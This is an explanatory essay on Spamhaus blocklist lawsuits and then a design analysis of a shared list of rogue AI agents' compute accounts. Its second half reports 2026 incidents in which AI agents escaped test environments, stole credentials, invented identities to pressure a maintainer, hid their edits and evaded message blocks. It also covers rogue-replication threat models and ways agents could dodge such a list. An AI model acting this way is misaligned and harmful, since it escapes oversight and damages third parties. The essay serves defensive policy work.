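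In a dispute about evidence, Hamilton also remarked that "Spamhaus itself did not actually block any email", but only provided a list that ISPs used to do so. e360 had wanted the names of Spamhaus' staff because it thought they might know how many of e360's messages receivers had blocked. Hamilton thought this unlikely, since the receivers did the blocking and Spamhaus gave the list away without recording who used it. He was not ruling on whether a list operator is responsible for what receivers do, so his remark did not give Spamhaus a complete defence. The default judgment had already made Spamhaus liable for interfering with e360's business, and it stayed liable.

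Spamhaus called the outcome a victory, and it was one financially, because the court also made e360 pay the costs of the appeal. But no court ever decided whether the listing was lawful. The court ruled by default in 2006, without examining e360's mail. A hearing on a new injunction might have led it to do so, but e360 had gone out of business by the time of the trial and no longer needed an injunction.

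### DatabaseUSA, another default

Thirteen years after the first default, DatabaseUSA, a marketing data company in Nebraska, sued Spamhaus on the same kinds of claims. Spamhaus had added the company to the DBL, its list of domains with a poor reputation, in May 2017, removed it in November and then listed it again. DatabaseUSA followed the removal procedure and repeatedly asked for an explanation. In June 2019 Spamhaus replied, "We do not discuss criteria for inclusion in DBL", and added only that the domain matched several of them.

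DatabaseUSA sued that September and had the papers served on Spamhaus' legal agent in London, but Spamhaus did not respond. On 5 May 2020, Judge Joseph Bataillon accepted DatabaseUSA's claims of defamation and interference because Spamhaus had not contested them, according to the ruling reproduced by The Internet Patrol.

Bataillon was much more careful about the remedy, and followed the e360 decisions closely. DatabaseUSA claimed about $6 million in lost revenue over three years and an $18 million loss in the value of its business. He refused to award either amount and gave the company 30 days to calculate its lost profits. He also refused an injunction that would have required Spamhaus to get his permission before listing the company again. He said that he had no standards for judging whether a domain belonged on the DBL, and that he could not weigh the hardship to each side after hearing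 from only one.

DatabaseUSA, which was by then in bankruptcy proceedings, never proved any lost profits. It asked for one dollar and a narrower injunction, and this time Bataillon largely agreed. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Injunction in Libel Case Against the Spamhaus Project*, the order told Spamhaus to do two things:

1. Publish a statement on its website that it had wrongly listed DatabaseUSA from May 2017 until the date of the order.
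2. If it listed the company again, give it the reasons and explain how to get off the list.

The second requirement is reasonable, because a company that has followed the removal procedure for two years should be able to find out what it is supposed to fix. Spamhaus could presumably have met the requirement without revealing its spamtraps or exact criteria.

The legal reasoning behind the order is weaker. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who specialises in free speech, agreed that a court may forbid someone to repeat a statement it has found libellous. But he thought this order went further than the precedents allow, because it forced Spamhaus to publish a retraction and to explain itself in future. Bataillon had also treated the DBL as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection. Volokh objected that this category is for advertising, and that Spamhaus' listing was more like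 an independent review of someone else's product.

The judge also changed his mind about the hardships. In May he couldn't weigh them because Spamhaus hadn't appeared. In the later ruling he found that the burden on Spamhaus was slight, although it still hadn't appeared.

Nobody tested the accusation itself either. DatabaseUSA said the DBL claimed to list only domains involved in things like phishing, fraud and malware. Yet Spamhaus' description of the list, which Bataillon quoted in May, also covered domains with a "poor reputation due to many heuristics". Spamhaus could have argued that the listing accused the company of nothing worse than a poor reputation, but it did not appear, so the court declared the listing wrongful based only on DatabaseUSA's account.

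### Why an American order is hard to enforce

Spamhaus may still have had a good reason to stay away. Volokh quotes its position that it has "no U.S. ties or presence" and does not recognise orders from American courts. If an American judge orders a foreign organisation to pay and it has no property or staff in the United States, the plaintiff has to ask a court in the organisation's home country to enforce the order.

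Volokh suspected that an English court would enforce the judgment only if it agreed that Spamhaus was subject to Nebraska's jurisdiction, which he thought was far from clear. A reader of The Internet Patrol quoted the UK Supreme Court's rule that the defendant must have been present in the foreign country or have voluntarily submitted to its courts. This gives a foreign list operator a perverse incentive to ignore the case. If it argues in an American court that its listing was correct, it may be submitting to the court's authority, and it may have to pay if it loses. If it ignores the case, it will lose, but the judgment may be worth very little.

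In the e360 case, Spamhaus lost the right to challenge the court's jurisdiction because it appeared and then withdrew. Hamilton noted in his 2011 ruling that whether a defendant has appeared at all makes a crucial difference. If Spamhaus had never appeared, it could have challenged jurisdiction afterwards. It did not repeat the mistake in the Nebraska case.

Bataillon's finding of jurisdiction looks weak. He held that Spamhaus was "essentially at home" in Nebraska because it constantly sold its services to providers that did business there, but that reasoning would make a British organisation at home in almost every American state. He also relied on the e360 courts having found jurisdiction, when the Seventh Circuit had only held that Spamhaus gave up the right to object. An English judge asked to enforce the judgment would have had plenty of reasons to hesitate. It is unclear whether DatabaseUSA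 tried to enforce it in England, or whether Spamhaus ever published the correction.

Being based abroad does not completely protect a list operator. The attempt to suspend `spamhaus.org` failed because Kocoras thought it disproportionate, and a different judge might have ordered it. An operator in London can also be sued in the English courts.

### The ROKSO libel case in England

Craig Ames and Robert McGee, two businessmen living in California, sued Spamhaus and Steve Linford for libel in July 2014, with smaller claims over the publication of their addresses and a photograph. They had set up a bulk email company, Blackstar Media, sold it to an English firm in 2011, and continued to work for that firm. In February 2014 Spamhaus put them on ROKSO and at the top of its list of the world's ten worst spammers, where it described "a major league snowshoe operation" with falsified records. Spamhaus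 removed the entries at the end of May, after the men's solicitors wrote to it.

Spamhaus asked the High Court to dismiss the case before trial. It argued that two men in California had hardly any reputation in England to damage, and that only 176 people in the UK had looked at the pages about them. Since 2014, English law has required a libel claimant to show that a statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation.

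McGee's emails to Spamhaus also hurt the case. When asking it to remove the entry, McGee, who owned two cupcake shops, wrote that he and Ames had left the email business in 2011 and that "cupcake buyers and motorsports clients don't consult the Spamhaus lists". The first claim was false, and both men now said the second was also wrong. They said they had misled Spamhaus in the hope of getting off the list.

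On 27 January 2015, the judge in *Ames v The Spamhaus Project Limited* let the case go ahead, finding that the two men had a real prospect of proving serious harm (Warby, 2015). He did not trust Spamhaus's figure of 176 visitors, because Spamhaus had first said it couldn't count them and then produced a number three days before the hearing. Others had also repeated the accusation elsewhere on the web.

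Spamhaus's reputation counted against it in this case. Its own evidence described it as "enormously respected and influential", with more than 2,500 ISPs relying on it. Warby reasoned that people who read an accusation on its website would very likely believe it and refuse to deal with the men. A list operator needs a reputation for accuracy before receivers will use its list, but in England that reputation also makes it easier to sue the operator over its mistakes.

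The judgment also gives a rare look at how Spamhaus gathers evidence. One report Spamhaus used to justify the listing came from an internet provider in Moldova. Warby saw some support for the claimants' argument that the provider had reported them because it had seen one of their businesses named on Spamhaus' own SBL. If so, Spamhaus treated a report based on its own listing as independent confirmation. ROKSO's rule of three terminations raises the same worry. This one doubtful case is some evidence that the problem occurs, but it doesn't show that it was common.

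Warby did not decide whether the accusation was true. Spamhaus said it had overwhelming evidence and expected to rely on truth and the public interest as defences. The claimants' barrister replied that Spamhaus had not produced any example of spam from either man. Warby also let the claimants add a claim for publication in the United States, where far more people who mattered to them were likely to have read the entries. An English court that Spamhaus could not ignore might now award damages for harm done in America.

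The case never went to trial. According to Word to the Wise, Spamhaus announced a settlement in June 2015 under which the claimants paid its legal fees. If Spamhaus' account is accurate, the payment suggests that the claimants no longer expected to win or could no longer afford to continue, since claimants with a strong case don't usually pay the other side's fees.

### Section 230 and the receiver that blocks

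A blocked sender could sue the receiver instead of the list operator, as Harris did in 2000. e360 sued Comcast, a large American internet provider that had refused its mail, and lost on 10 April 2008. The decision shows why suing an American receiver rarely works.

Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protected Comcast. Under its first part, an online service is not liable for voluntarily blocking, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable. Comcast had to have honestly considered e360's messages objectionable, but it did not have to prove that they were spam.

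CircleID's *If It Spams Like a Duck…*, by the anti-spam expert J.D. Falk, summarises Judge James Zagel's reasoning in e360's lawsuit against Comcast. e360 said that it complied with the CAN-SPAM Act, but Zagel held that this did not take away a provider's right to make "its own good faith judgement", so a provider can refuse to deliver email that is legal to send. He also dismissed e360's arguments that Comcast had let other companies' bulk mail through and that rejecting e360's messages amounted to an attack on e360's servers.

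Zagel wrote that some people, perhaps most Americans, would call e360 a spammer, and he didn't need to decide whether they were right. Spamhaus later overstated this, writing that he had "formally called" e360 a spammer.

Section 230's protection is less certain for the list operator, which doesn't block anything itself. The second part of (c)(2) is the most useful to it, because it covers those who give others the technical means to block objectionable material, a description that fits a DNS blocklist well. In 2009 a federal appeals court in California applied this part to Kaspersky, an antivirus company whose product had blocked another firm's software as adware. Ten years later the same court held that section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a rival's product for anticompetitive reasons. That limit should pose little problem for a non-profit list operator that sells nothing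 to senders.

Another part of the section, (c)(1), protects those who pass on other people's information. In *OptInRealBig.com, LLC v. IronPort Systems, Inc.* (2004), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied it to SpamCop, a service that forwarded its users' spam complaints to the sender's internet providers. OptIn, a bulk mailer, was losing its connections as a result. SpamCop said it had received 89,000 reports about OptIn in one month. It removed the complainants' addresses so that OptIn couldn't just stop mailing those people, and it warned providers that it had not checked the complaints. The court held that SpamCop was immune because it had not changed what its users wrote.

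The judge added, correctly, that the providers made the final decision to cut OptIn off, but some of them had little choice. The owner of one small hosting company said he dropped customers solely because of SpamCop complaints, since his own provider would otherwise have disconnected him.

This ruling would help a list operator that only passes on reports. It would help Spamhaus much less, because its investigators and software draw their own conclusions from the evidence. An SBL entry is Spamhaus' own statement, so it would have to rely on the protection for those who supply the means of blocking. Even then, a court could reasonably protect the code that a mail server reads but let a man sue over a web page that calls him the world's worst spammer.

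No American court decided whether section 230 protected Spamhaus in either of its own cases. A reader commenting on Techdirt's *Appeals Court Tosses Out $11 Million Ruling Against Spamhaus... For Now* (2007) argued that American law made Spamhaus immune for listing e360. That may well be right, but a defendant has to raise section 230 as a defence, and Spamhaus had abandoned its defence in Illinois and offered none in Nebraska. Section 230 didn't help Spamhaus in the Ames case either, because England has no equivalent that protects a list operator's own accusations.

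## How a shared list of rogue-agent compute accounts would work

Nobody seems to have made a shared list of rogue AI agents' accounts, so no court has ruled on one. There may also be no accounts to list yet, since as of early December 2026 nobody has publicly confirmed a rogue AI agent that pays for its own computers and keeps itself running. But in tests during 2026, agents used other people's accounts, invented identities and ran programs on computers they had no permission to use.

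### What agents have done so far

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described how a rogue agent might support itself through what it calls rogue replication. The agent runs on a stolen or leaked copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It earns or steals money, rents GPUs, starts more copies of itself and spreads them out so that no single shutdown stops them all. A shared list would interfere with renting GPUs, which the agent has to do again each time a provider closes its account.

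The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the necessary skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but had trouble copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. Success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models would probably fail in real conditions, and it had no evidence that any had tried to replicate unprompted. These results are more than a year old, and there don't seem to be newer published ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they are a poor guide to what an agent could do today.

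In July 2026 AISI ran 122 hacking exercises on simulated networks, with open internet access and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Those 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

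In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people on the code-sharing site GitHub to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI (2026) described the case again in October after investigating the model's behaviour. One agent also left accounts behind with instructions, and later agents found and used them. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities, in fully simulated tests.

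OpenAI had a more serious incident the same month. Models it was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) found that the models had also used login details exposed on the internet to enter four accounts at four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data.

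Agents in an unrelated OpenAI experiment had already gone a little further in May. OpenAI reported that they found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used one to set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face's servers, in effect obtaining hosting in somebody else's name. From late June, agents also kept administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal servers for more than a week, so difficulty keeping access may no longer limit them much.

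None of these agents was supporting itself. They were trying to complete tasks they had been given, in tests that AISI and OpenAI ran and could stop once they noticed the behavior. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AIs have already broken into systems and out of them, but that full escape is still hypothetical. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reports on a malicious agent outside the laboratories that looks for exposed AI models to hijack for cryptomining. Somebody usually collects the money from cryptomining, so this was probably a criminal's tool rather than a rogue agent.

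No one seems to have published a proposal for compute providers to share rogue agents' account details. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the nearest thing, METR's call for AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against their developers' intentions and to investigate the most serious in depth. Such logs would hold much of the evidence a list needs, though METR mainly wants to know why agents misbehave, and a compute provider needs to know which customer to look at.

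### What an entry would contain

A Spamhaus entry is useful everywhere because any computer can see the IP address of a machine that contacts it. A compute account is visible only to the provider that opened it, so if one provider announces that customer 48213 is a rogue agent, other providers can't act on that, because the agent will have a different customer number with them. A shared list therefore has to identify an agent by something it brings from one provider to the next.

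The candidates differ in how easily an agent could replace them and in who else a listing might hit. These are rough judgements:

| What an agent might reuse | Cost of replacing it | Who else a listing might hit |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Almost nothing | Its real owner, if stolen |
| Phone number | Small | The number's next owner |
| IP address used to log in | Small | Other users of the same proxy or internet provider |
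| Payment card | Moderate | The cardholder, if stolen |
| Identity document | High, if providers check it properly | The person whose identity the agent stole |
| Outside server or account that the agent's copies report to | Moderate, since every copy has to learn the new one | Its real owner, if hijacked |

The OpenAI incident shows how an outside account can link two investigations. The agents kept stolen credentials and attack code in an account at a storage company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI and Hugging Face independently found this account, and it helped them establish on 20 July that they were probably investigating the same attack. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier, on 16 July. A shared list might have saved some of that time if OpenAI had been checking its traffic against it, but the break-in had ended by 13 July.

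The Organization 1 account also belonged to a real user whose login details had been exposed. Listing that user as a rogue agent would have affected a victim, much as listing the hijacked address ranges affected Siemens. So the list would need a separate category for stolen accounts, and those entries should expire once the owner has changed the password.

An entry with several identifying details is much better than an entry with one. Two customers who log in through the same proxy may be strangers, but if they also share a payment card and report to the same outside server, they are almost certainly connected. ROKSO records collected aliases, addresses and phone numbers for the same reason.

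### What would count as evidence

People who receive spam can recognize it, but a compute provider may see nothing wrong with a rogue agent's account. The provider knows who pays, how much processing and traffic each server uses and where the traffic goes, but it doesn't normally look inside its customers' machines. A rogue agent that pays its bills and runs a language model on rented GPUs looks like many start-ups.

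An agent with a responsible owner can look worse than a rogue one. In May 2026 somebody set an agent to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network, and gave it access to an Amazon cloud account with no spending limit. According to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), the agent spent $6,531 in a day. It rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each for a job that one server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Sudden heavy use by a program that scans a network looks suspicious, but a person had authorised it and had to ask for donations to pay the bill.

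In the July incident, the agents worked through other people's accounts, which made them even harder to spot. They created load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over several machines, in OpenAI's own public cloud environment. To the cloud company, this would have looked like a large customer adding equipment. The agents also relayed traffic through an application they had taken over, which a customer of Modal, a compute provider, had left open to the internet. Modal confirmed that its platform had not been compromised. The abuse took place inside a legitimate customer's container, where a provider has little reason to look.

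The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes the agents' escape onto the internet as "unauthorized resource acquisition", one of its indicators that people are losing control of an AI system. This is a good indicator for OpenAI, which knew what it had authorised, but a compute provider can't apply the same test because it doesn't know what its customers have authorised their software to do.

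The list operator would have to get most of its evidence from others. AI developers have the best evidence, because their logs record what a model did and which credentials it used. Victims such as Hugging Face can report the machines and accounts that attacked them. The nearest equivalent of a spamtrap would be a planted credential, a login key that the operator leaves in a public place where nobody has an honest reason to try it. In July one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and passed them on to the other agents, so this trap would probably catch some agents. But human thieves also collect exposed keys, so although a login attempt with a planted key would be good evidence of attempted theft, it would do very little to show whether an AI system was acting alone.

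The hardest thing to establish is that no responsible person controls the agent. Asking the customer isn't enough, because an agent that can invent a GitHub user can also invent a manager. Asking the model doesn't help much either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the AISI incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It found similar results in other companies' models.

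Spamhaus avoided a problem like this when it defined spam by permission, which a sender can prove, and ignored whether the mail was legal. A compute list could borrow the idea by listing an account if it is used for abuse and no identifiable person takes responsibility within, say, 48 hours. This rule doesn't mention AI, so it would also catch some human criminals, which is acceptable. It would miss a rogue agent that pays its bills and harms nobody, but providers would probably not find that agent anyway.

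### The lookup

A provider could check a new customer through DNS, much as a mail server checks an IP address. Suppose that someone applies for an account with the email address `agent@example.com`:

1. The provider puts the address into a standard form, for example all lower case.
2. It computes a hash of the address, a string of fixed length that is always the same for the same input and that nobody can directly turn back into the address.
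3. It adds the list's domain to the hash and sends a DNS query, or searches its own copy of the list.
4. It reads the answer. One code might mean that an AI developer has confirmed the entry, another that a single provider has reported it, and a third that the details belong to a victim of theft.

Hashing does little to hide phone numbers. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a modern GPU can compute billions of simple hashes a second, so anybody with a copy of the list could recover every phone number on it within seconds. The list operator could prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. But then every provider that computes its own hashes would need the key, and a key shared by hundreds of companies would probably leak before long.

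The list operator also has a reason to keep outsiders from querying the list. Anyone can look up an IP address on Spamhaus's lists, including the spammer using it. If an agent could do the same with its email addresses and payment cards, it would discard the listed ones and apply for accounts with the rest. Letting only providers query the list makes this harder, though an agent can still learn something from whether a provider rejects its application.

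Queries sent to the operator would reveal who is applying to which provider, and providers don't normally want an outsider to know who their new customers are. They could avoid this by keeping a local copy of the list, as the heaviest users of Spamhaus already do to save time.

A mail server has to check every connection almost instantly, but a compute provider can take an hour over a new customer, which leaves time for a person to review a doubtful match. Checking only at sign-up would miss an agent that opened its account before another provider listed it, so providers would also have to compare each new entry with their existing customers. A match there may involve a business already running on their servers.

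### What a provider could do with a match

When a mail server wrongly refuses a message, the sender usually gets a notice and can phone instead, but a compute provider that wrongly suspends an account may take a shop's website, order system and customer records offline all at once. A provider therefore needs some responses milder than suspension.

| Response | Effect on a rogue agent | Harm to an innocent customer | Evidence that would justify it |
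|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more proof of identity | Stops an agent that can't produce a convincing person | Delay and some loss of privacy | One weak match |
| Limit use | Keeps the agent small | Little for most customers, but serious for a company that needs many GPUs | One weak match, or simply a new account |
| Refuse a new account | Sends the agent to another provider | Has to look elsewhere, and may find nobody if every provider follows the list | A strong match |
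| Suspend an existing account | Stops the agent's work there at once | May stop the business | A strong match that a person has reviewed |

Limits are the most attractive of these because a provider doesn't have to decide whether anyone is rogue. A cap of $100 a day would have cut the DN42 bill by more than 98%. An agent could respond by opening fifty small accounts, which works well for relaying traffic but badly for running a large model, because the model needs several GPUs with very fast connections between them.

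Refusing a new customer does much less harm than suspending an existing one, because a new customer hasn't built anything on the provider's servers yet. This is true only while other providers make their own decisions. If they all refuse anyone who matches the shared list, a wrongly listed start-up can't rent a server anywhere, and is in the same position as a company on the SBL that can't reach its customers by email.

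If a provider warns customers before suspending their accounts, an innocent customer could often clear up the mistake in a day, but a rogue agent could use that day to copy itself elsewhere. Since most matches will probably be weak, it seems right to give the warning unless an attack is under way. The provider should also freeze the machines and keep their contents instead of deleting them, as OpenAI did on 5 July when it took a compromised server offline and preserved its storage. An innocent customer then gets everything back, and investigators can see what a guilty one was doing.

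Some providers will probably ignore these distinctions, as mail servers often do with the codes of a combined list. A provider that treated every match alike would suspend a customer over a single unconfirmed report. The list operator could reduce this risk by publishing strong and weak entries as separate lists, so that a provider gets the weak ones only if it asks for them.

### How many innocent customers would be caught

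Because rogue agents' accounts would be rare, even a very accurate test would mostly list accounts that don't belong to rogue agents. The inputs below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates.

Suppose that providers have 1,000,000 accounts between them and that rogue agents hold 50. A test of usage patterns catches 80% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It then flags:

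- 50 × 0.8 = 40 rogue accounts
- 999,950 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 innocent accounts

The test is wrong about only one innocent customer in a thousand, yet about 96% of the accounts it flags are innocent.

Suppose the providers apply a second test, such as an identity check, to the 1,040 flagged accounts. It also catches 80% of rogue accounts, and it wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If the two tests are independent, 40 × 0.8 = 32 rogue accounts and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 innocent accounts remain on the list. About 76% of the entries are now correct, but the list misses 18 of the 50 rogue accounts.

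The odds that an account is rogue start at about 1 to 20,000. A rogue account is 800 times as likely as an innocent one to be flagged by the usage test (80% divided by 0.1%), so the odds for a flagged account are 1 to 25. A rogue account is also 80 times as likely to fail the identity check, so the odds for a flagged account that fails it are 80 to 25, or 3.2 to 1.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the two tests' errors are independent, and they may well not be. For example, a small research company in a country where few people have credit cards might pay with a prepaid card, connect through a VPN, and run software that starts GPUs in the middle of the night. The software triggers the usage test. If both the usage test and the identity check also count the VPN and the card against the company, the same facts count twice. If the identity check fails 30% of the innocent customers whom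 the usage test flagged, 300 innocent accounts stay on the list.

| Assumptions | Rogue entries | Innocent entries | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage test only | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Both tests, independent | 32 | 10 | 76% |
| Both tests, identity check fails 30% of the innocent accounts already flagged | 32 | 300 | 10% |
| Both tests, independent, 5 rogue accounts in total | about 3 | 10 | 24% |
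| Both tests, independent, no rogue accounts | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Overlap between the tests could also add up to eight rogue accounts to the list, since an agent clumsy enough to fail one test may fail the other. The other 32 of the 40 rogue accounts that the usage test flagged are already listed, and eight more don't make up for 290 more innocent ones.

Reports from two providers can overlap in the same way. If the second provider became suspicious only because it saw the first one's entry, its report adds no independent evidence, as may have happened with the Moldovan report in the Ames case. The operators of a compute list should record what prompted each report and not count any prompted by the list itself.

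Nobody has confirmed a self-sustaining rogue agent, so the last row of the table may describe the present. Without confirmed cases, nobody can measure whether a test catches 80% of such agents or 8%.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for very rare events in about 481 million transcripts of activity by Anthropic's models. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Anthropic then had Claude review. The search found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one for every two million or more flagged transcripts. Anthropic already knew about all four, and the search found no others as serious. An earlier, much smaller scan had missed one of the four because it didn't include the relevant transcripts.

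Anthropic could use such a loose first pass because a wrong flag wasted only some computing time. It also had a full record of what the model did. A compute provider that suspends accounts based on the first pass has neither advantage.

If an extra identity check costs an innocent customer roughly $20 in time and trouble, and a wrongful suspension costs roughly $10,000, then checking the 1,000 innocent customers flagged by the usage test would cost them $20,000 in total, while suspending them all would cost $10 million. If the tests are independent, suspending the 10 who also fail the identity check would cost $100,000. The usage test should therefore decide only whom to check. The 42 accounts that fail both tests are few enough for a person to examine each one before suspending any.

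### How an agent could get round the list

Spammers move to addresses that aren't listed yet, and an agent could similarly switch to new identities. In the AISI incident, an agent had already created several identities and considered adopting another when someone challenged it. The list can't prevent this, but it can make it difficult, depending on what the providers ask for.

Suppose that an agent earns $20 a day more than it pays in rent, and that a provider finds and lists each of its identities after ten days. Suppose also that an identity consisting of an email address and a phone number costs $5, and that one that passes a careful document check costs $500. The $5 identity pays for itself in six hours. The $500 identity would need 25 days, so the agent loses $300 on each one. A list is therefore worth much more to providers that check identities properly than to those that accept any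 email address, which get very little from it. The calculation also assumes that the agent has to earn its money. An agent that has stolen a million dollars could easily afford $500 identities.

Stolen accounts are harder to deal with. The agents in the OpenAI incident used other people's logins because these were exposed online, and an established customer's account has a payment history and high limits that a new account lacks. The remedy is to tell the owner and cancel the stolen credentials quickly. Hugging Face had already replaced two of its stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it. A shared list could help spread such warnings, but its entries should name the stolen credential rather than the customer.

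Whoever closes or cleans up an account also has to remove what the agent left behind, because the next agent may be able to use it. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found signing-key material and code from the earlier incident in a storage area they could read without logging in. They used these to make themselves administrators again. AISI's agents likewise picked up accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

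Resellers create another gap. A company may rent a thousand servers from a large provider and rent them out again by the hour, perhaps to customers who pay anonymously, as RDP.monster did with remote desktops. The provider knows only the reseller, so it can't check the reseller's customers against the list. It could require resellers to check the list themselves. If one refused, the provider would face the dilemma of escalation again and have to either tolerate the rogue agent or suspend all the reseller's customers.

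An agent may also change its methods faster than providers can agree on an entry. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had been using to pass messages through an internal server. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found a way to pass messages in folder names. This is a reason for entries to list payment details and verified identities rather than describe methods.

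Finally, an agent may not need a compute account. It could run on hijacked machines, use exposed AI models of the kind Fadilpašić describes, or stay on the computers of the company that built it. METR has studied whether AI models could start "rogue deployments" of this last kind. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that a model might seek the extra computing power because developers train models to pursue assigned problems very aggressively, and the models often cheat on hard ones. An agent running on its developer's servers would never apply to a compute provider, so only the developer could find it.

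## Who could run such a list and why providers would follow it

A mail operator that stops using Spamhaus gets more spam the same day, but a compute provider that ignores a list of rogue agents keeps a paying customer, and the agent's victims are elsewhere. Economists call harm to people outside a deal a negative externality, and van Eeten expects companies to invest too little in security wherever one arises.

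A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the list's accuracy matters. Suppose a customer who matches the list would bring the provider $5,000 in profit. If the provider suspends the account, it loses that profit, plus $10,000 in refunds, legal advice and goodwill if the customer is innocent. If 76% of the list's entries are correct, suspension costs the provider 5,000 + 0.24 × 10,000 = $7,400 on average. Suspension therefore pays only if keeping a rogue customer would cost the provider more than 7,400 / 0.76, or about $9,700. If only 10% of entries are correct, that figure rises to $140,000. The provider's calculation doesn't include the harm to the agent's victims.

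### What could replace the missing motive

Providers already lose money when customers pay with stolen cards, because the bank takes the payment back after the provider has supplied the computing. Kelly and Saade's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (2025) describes the resulting checks. ("IaaS", infrastructure as a service, means renting out servers.) Providers compare an applicant's IP address, location, email domain and payment details, and may ask a suspicious applicant to turn off a VPN or hold an identity document up to the camera. Providers also lose money on stolen accounts when the owner refuses to pay for an intruder's computing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* reports that criminals run an active market in stolen cloud logins, often for dormant accounts.

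Providers would therefore probably be quick to adopt a list that warned of stolen cards and accounts. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also predicts that authenticated payment will limit rogue actors. But an agent that earns its own money and pays on time costs the provider nothing, and this kind of agent is the best able to keep running.

Reputational pressure works on companies that need a good reputation. The address-leasing company that Anfalovas describes tightened its rules because a growing number of SBL listings was hurting its reputation. But one Dutch host has appeared on lists of the worst hosting companies since the early 2010s. It changed its name several times, moved its registration to the Seychelles and was still in business in 2025.

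Investigators copied that host's records in a raid in September 2020, and the records give a rare view of what does make such a company act. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) analyzes 1.3 million abuse reports from nine years and calculates how often the host notified the customer responsible.

| Who reported the abuse | Share of reports that led to a notification |
|---|---|
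| All reporters | 2.6% |
| All reporters, leaving out copyright complaints | 9.7% |
| British and Dutch child-abuse hotlines | 16% and 24% |
| PhishLabs and Netcraft, on phishing | 54% and 72% |
| Spamhaus, on spam | 60% |
| Spamhaus, on scanning and comment spam | 83% |
| Spamhaus, on servers that control botnets | 84% |

A December 2011 message from the host to a customer shows why Spamhaus did so well. The host wrote that when Spamhaus listed the customer's addresses, "we didn't care". Spamhaus then listed larger ranges and finally the whole network, and thousands of people couldn't send email. The host also took notice of Level 3, a carrier it exchanged traffic with, probably because it feared losing the connection.

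This is very good evidence that refusing a host's traffic gets its attention, but it comes from one company, and a notification doesn't mean the abuse stopped. The host sometimes evaded a listing by relaying its customers' mail through unlisted addresses. Netcraft and PhishLabs, which lack Spamhaus' power over email, also got most of their reports acted on, apparently because they checked them carefully and gave full details.

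Networks could put pressure on compute providers that ignore the list by refusing their traffic. Most GPU customers need to download data and serve users, so a block would hurt the provider's business. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* predicts that companies will ban services that tolerate bad agents, which would give those services a strong reason to prevent abuse. But Krebs on Security (2024) reports an expert's view that many network operators hesitate to block addresses belonging to the major clouds, because they would lose legitimate services too. The threat would therefore work mainly on small providers. Blocking a provider merely for not subscribing, as Perritt feared MAPS might do to ISPs, would also be unfair. Blocking is easier to justify when a provider has ignored specific reports that outsiders can check.

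Self-protection may be a better motive. The Dutch host terminated only four customers over abuse, all for flooding other computers with traffic, which was also clogging its own network. A rogue agent can similarly endanger its host. A provider that keeps an agent like the ones that broke into Hugging Face is giving an intruder a customer's access to its systems. This should worry any competent provider, but self-protection gives providers less reason to remove an agent that only attacks others.

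The law could supply the rest. The Dutch host's notification rate for reports of child sexual abuse material rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020, as the government put more pressure on bad hosts and the company opened a website for removal requests. Yet letters and visits from the authorities had no overall effect on the ten hosts in van Eeten's earlier study. A legal duty to answer each report by a deadline would probably do more than general encouragement, but it would also have drawbacks. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, warned that a proposed US reporting rule might push law-abiding foreign customers to non-American clouds.

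A blocklist works for a mail operator even if no one else uses it, but compute providers, however well-motivated, would depend on one another. If nine providers refuse an agent and the tenth accepts it, the nine have achieved very little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly argues that coordination is the difficult part of identity checks, because a customer refused by one provider can split the work among others. Some companies may even compete for agents' business by making accounts easier to open. MailChannels' *Cloudflare and Stripe have an abuse problem* argues that this pushes the burden of abuse onto companies downstream. MailChannels is one of those companies, but the argument is sound. An agent that runs a large model has fewer providers to choose from, so a list followed by most large providers could still slow it down.

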